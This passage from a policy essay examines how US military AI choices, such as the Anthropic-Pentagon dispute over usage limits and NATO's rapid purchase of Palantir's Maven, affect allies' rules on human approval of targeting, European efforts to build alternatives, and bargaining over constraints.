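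Rosen also expects immediate practical problems. Some NATO and Five Eyes partners had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms and joint programmes. They had to ask whether they could lawfully keep using the models, who would pay to replace them, and how soon Washington might demand replacement. Britain was exposed because its defence ministry gets Claude mainly through Palantir, an American software company. Lin's ruling eased some of these worries by blocking the order to contractors, but others remain because of the Washington court's decision.

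Anthropic's limits were never designed for allies, though. Its first condition concerned surveillance within the United States, and Rosen notes that neither its agreement nor OpenAI's with the Pentagon prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. The German government could not have relied on either company's terms to protect Germans from such surveillance.

OpenAI's agreement suggests that "any lawful use" doesn't have to remove every limit. The company accepted "all lawful purposes" but reportedly negotiated restrictions on domestic surveillance and a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. Its models run only in the cloud, and its security-cleared engineers work inside the Pentagon. The contract isn't public, so an ally can't tell how firm these limits are or whether they would apply to a joint operation.

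Experts interviewed for *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) disagreed about what Europe would do next. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the United States was setting norms "at an extremely low level". She thought European governments might buy American models to avoid falling behind, write stricter rules together, or do both. The lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem pointed to lawsuits as another source of pressure. The American government is hard to sue over a strike, but people might sue an AI company in other countries' courts for supplying a system that can't comply with the law. A company with offices across Europe might therefore keep some safeguards that the Pentagon doesn't want.

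### NATO's purchase of Maven

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system draws on many data feeds, including software that recognises targets automatically. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version for the command that runs its operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025).

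NATO bought Palantir's Maven in only six months, one of the fastest purchases in its history, and considered no competing bids. Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, quotes a NATO representative who said nine member states were already using Maven. This is one way a strong partner's choices spread, because once nine allies use a system, the others have a good reason to buy it too. By contrast, NATO still seems not to have published its certification standard for responsible AI.

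Maven became fully operational at NATO in June 2026, and the alliance's security board cleared it for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that his team was connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". One country's camera could then find a target for another country's missile. Each member that joins the chain makes it more useful, and a member that pauses for approval delays everyone who depends on its part.

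None of this shows that Maven has changed any member's rules on human approval. Maven is a decision-support system, and each state still decides whether its own aircraft will attack. According to NATO (2026), the platform can run any AI model, including those from the French company Mistral. The alliance could therefore replace a model it distrusts, though replacing the platform would be much harder.

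Users can also add their own limits. When David spoke to AFCEA, they had built nearly 50 applications inside Maven, and he expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. A cautious member could write an application that doesn't pass a target on until an officer has opened the picture. But the members would have to agree to use it, because it would protect only those who turned it on.

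### European efforts to depend less on American AI

Allies can avoid a supplier's rules by buying elsewhere. France and Germany opted out of NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). Both countries have since chosen ChapsVision, a French company, over Palantir to supply their domestic intelligence services. The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir* reports that they also agreed to examine a shared European system for military data and AI, starting from Arcadia, a French command platform.

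The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* describes how far each government had got by November 2026:

| Country | Plan | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| France | Build Arcadia with several suppliers | A version ready for field use by mid-2027 |
| Germany | Choose from a shortlist without Palantir | Deployment from 2027 |
| Netherlands | Replace the Palantir software it now uses | A European alternative within two years |

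These governments will give up some capability. A person familiar with Germany's plans said that the systems on its shortlist wouldn't match Palantir's, but should provide about 80% of what the German military needs within a year. NATO's top commander, an American general, said he had yet to find anything that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, thought Europe's knowledge was plentiful but "very fragmented".

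A European platform wouldn't necessarily be stricter. The new European products are meant to speed up decisions, including whom to attack, and the governments mostly talk about controlling their own data. Owning the software would let France require a person to approve every target, or remove that requirement without asking anyone. If each country builds its own platform, the allies will have to connect them, and the cautious ones may again feel pressure to match the fastest partner.

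### Who depends on whom

European worries grew in October 2026 after Ukraine reported that its forces' Starshield terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones, according to Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Starshield is a military service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Kyiv blamed Washington. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military decides the limits, while Trump said he was not responsible. Ukraine reported more disruptions in November, this time along the entire front.

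Palantir responded to these fears by promising that Maven has no "kill switch". Louis Mosley, one of its executives, said neither the company nor the American government could turn off NATO's system. That would protect NATO from a sudden shutdown but wouldn't guarantee new models, repairs or engineers, without which a targeting system would presumably become less useful every month. The White House memorandum protects American forces against their suppliers, and allies would want similar protection against both the supplier and Washington.

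Intelligence can create the same dependence. In October, Washington also reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence to Ukraine over its strikes on Russian refineries. The United States denied pausing any intelligence sharing, but it could have made the threat without carrying it out, and a threat alone can change a partner's behaviour.

Both Ukrainian cases complicate the idea that dependence on the United States loosens constraints, because in both the pressure was on Ukraine to do less. The speed limit on the terminals restricted Ukrainian drones, and a threat over refineries would have been an attempt to put a type of target off limits. Dependence gives influence to whichever state can more easily manage without the other, and that state may use it to tighten or loosen its partner's rules. Washington currently wants fewer limits on its own AI but has no general interest in letting its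 partners attack whatever they like.

The supplier's position isn't always secure either. Rosen mentions reports that the Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude in the war with Iran while trying to remove it. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If even the Pentagon couldn't replace a model immediately, a company or an ally that provides something scarce has some time to bargain.

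### Britain's rewards for moving quickly

Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data in August 2026 and announced its AI and autonomy partnership with the United States in September. It isn't clear whether either arrangement sets conditions on human control. Without such conditions, both reward a state for having a military AI programme, whatever limits that programme follows.

Battlefield data is valuable because peacetime exercises can't reproduce it. A program trained on thousands of images of real vehicles, some burnt out or covered in branches, should recognise more of them. A state already building such programs can use the data immediately, while one still debating whether to build them gets little from it. That state's generals can then cite Britain as an example of what a country loses by being cautious.

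The same data could help a cautious state. British testers could use it to measure how often a program mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry, and set limits accordingly. Britain's policy of context-appropriate human involvement still applies to its own weapons, whoever supplied the data. Ukraine could in principle set a stricter condition and share its images only for systems that require human approval, but a country under attack has stronger reasons to ask for weapons and money.

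### Secrecy is a separate problem

Allies often refuse to share things for reasons unrelated to constraints. An American analyst may be unable to show a British colleague an image because its marking forbids release to foreigners, and that would be true whether the image was for an autonomous drone or a crewed jet. Such refusals don't show whether alliances reward or punish caution.

The two kinds of refusal differ in what would end them. If a security clearance, better encryption or a server on national soil would be enough, the problem is secrecy. NATO's Maven, for example, needed security accreditation before it could run on classified networks. Germany's interest in keeping control of its data is also a secrecy concern. If the ally would share only after its partner added an approval step or excluded a type of target, the refusal concerns constraints. Canada's condition that its intelligence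 not be used to bomb suspected drug boats was a constraint of this sort.

Secrecy can loosen constraints indirectly. When a partner can't release the evidence behind a target, allied officers have to refuse the target or trust the partner's judgement. Refusing every time would make them useless to the coalition, so they may get used to trusting the partner. Dutch pilots at Hawija depended on a partner's intelligence in this way, and software that ranks secret data would make the habit easier to form. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing on a minimum set of facts to share with every target, such as the date of the image and the number of independent sources.

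### When each pressure should win

The stronger state weighs a limit against the ally's help, as in the earlier model. The cautious ally weighs the consequences of dropping the limit, such as legal risk or a lost vote in parliament, against losing its partner.

| The stronger state would rather | The cautious ally would rather | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the limit | Lose its partner than drop the limit | The stricter rule spreads |
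| Lose the ally than accept the limit | Drop the limit | The looser rule spreads |
| Accept the limit than lose the ally | Drop the limit than lose its partner | They bargain, and either rule may win |
| Lose the ally than accept the limit | Lose its partner than drop the limit | They fight apart |

The dispute between Spain and the United States over Iran ended close to the last row, despite American threats. Most disputes about AI probably belong in the third row, because allies rarely want to end an alliance over software.

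To illustrate that bargaining with invented numbers, suppose a shared targeting network is worth 20 to the United States and 50 to a small country on Russia's border. Accepting the limit would reduce the United States' benefit by 10, and giving it up would reduce the small country's by 15. The United States would gain 10 from a deal on the small country's terms, while the small country would gain 35 from a deal on American terms. Both want an agreement, but the small country has much more to lose if the talks fail, so it will probably give way.

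The ally could improve its position by buying elsewhere. If European software made the American network worth only 25 to the ally, it would gain 10 from giving way, the same as the United States. It could also bargain as part of a group. If five such countries insisted on the same limit, the United States would risk losing 100 instead of 20, while the cost of adding an approval mode might hardly rise, since American engineers would have to build it only once. The 24 NATO members that endorsed the A Coruña document without the United States could start by putting the same few requirements into all their contracts.

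Fear weakens each of these responses. A country expecting an invasion can't wait two years for a European platform, and its neighbours may break with it to get American help first. The country may even leave a treaty that requires the limit, as Finland and the Baltic states did with the treaty banning landmines.

Cautious allies have the most influence in peacetime, before they have bought the system or trained their staff to use it. When NATO bought Maven in March 2025, it could have required a record of every approval as a condition of the purchase. NATO can still ask for one, but Palantir now knows that the alliance's headquarters depend on its software.
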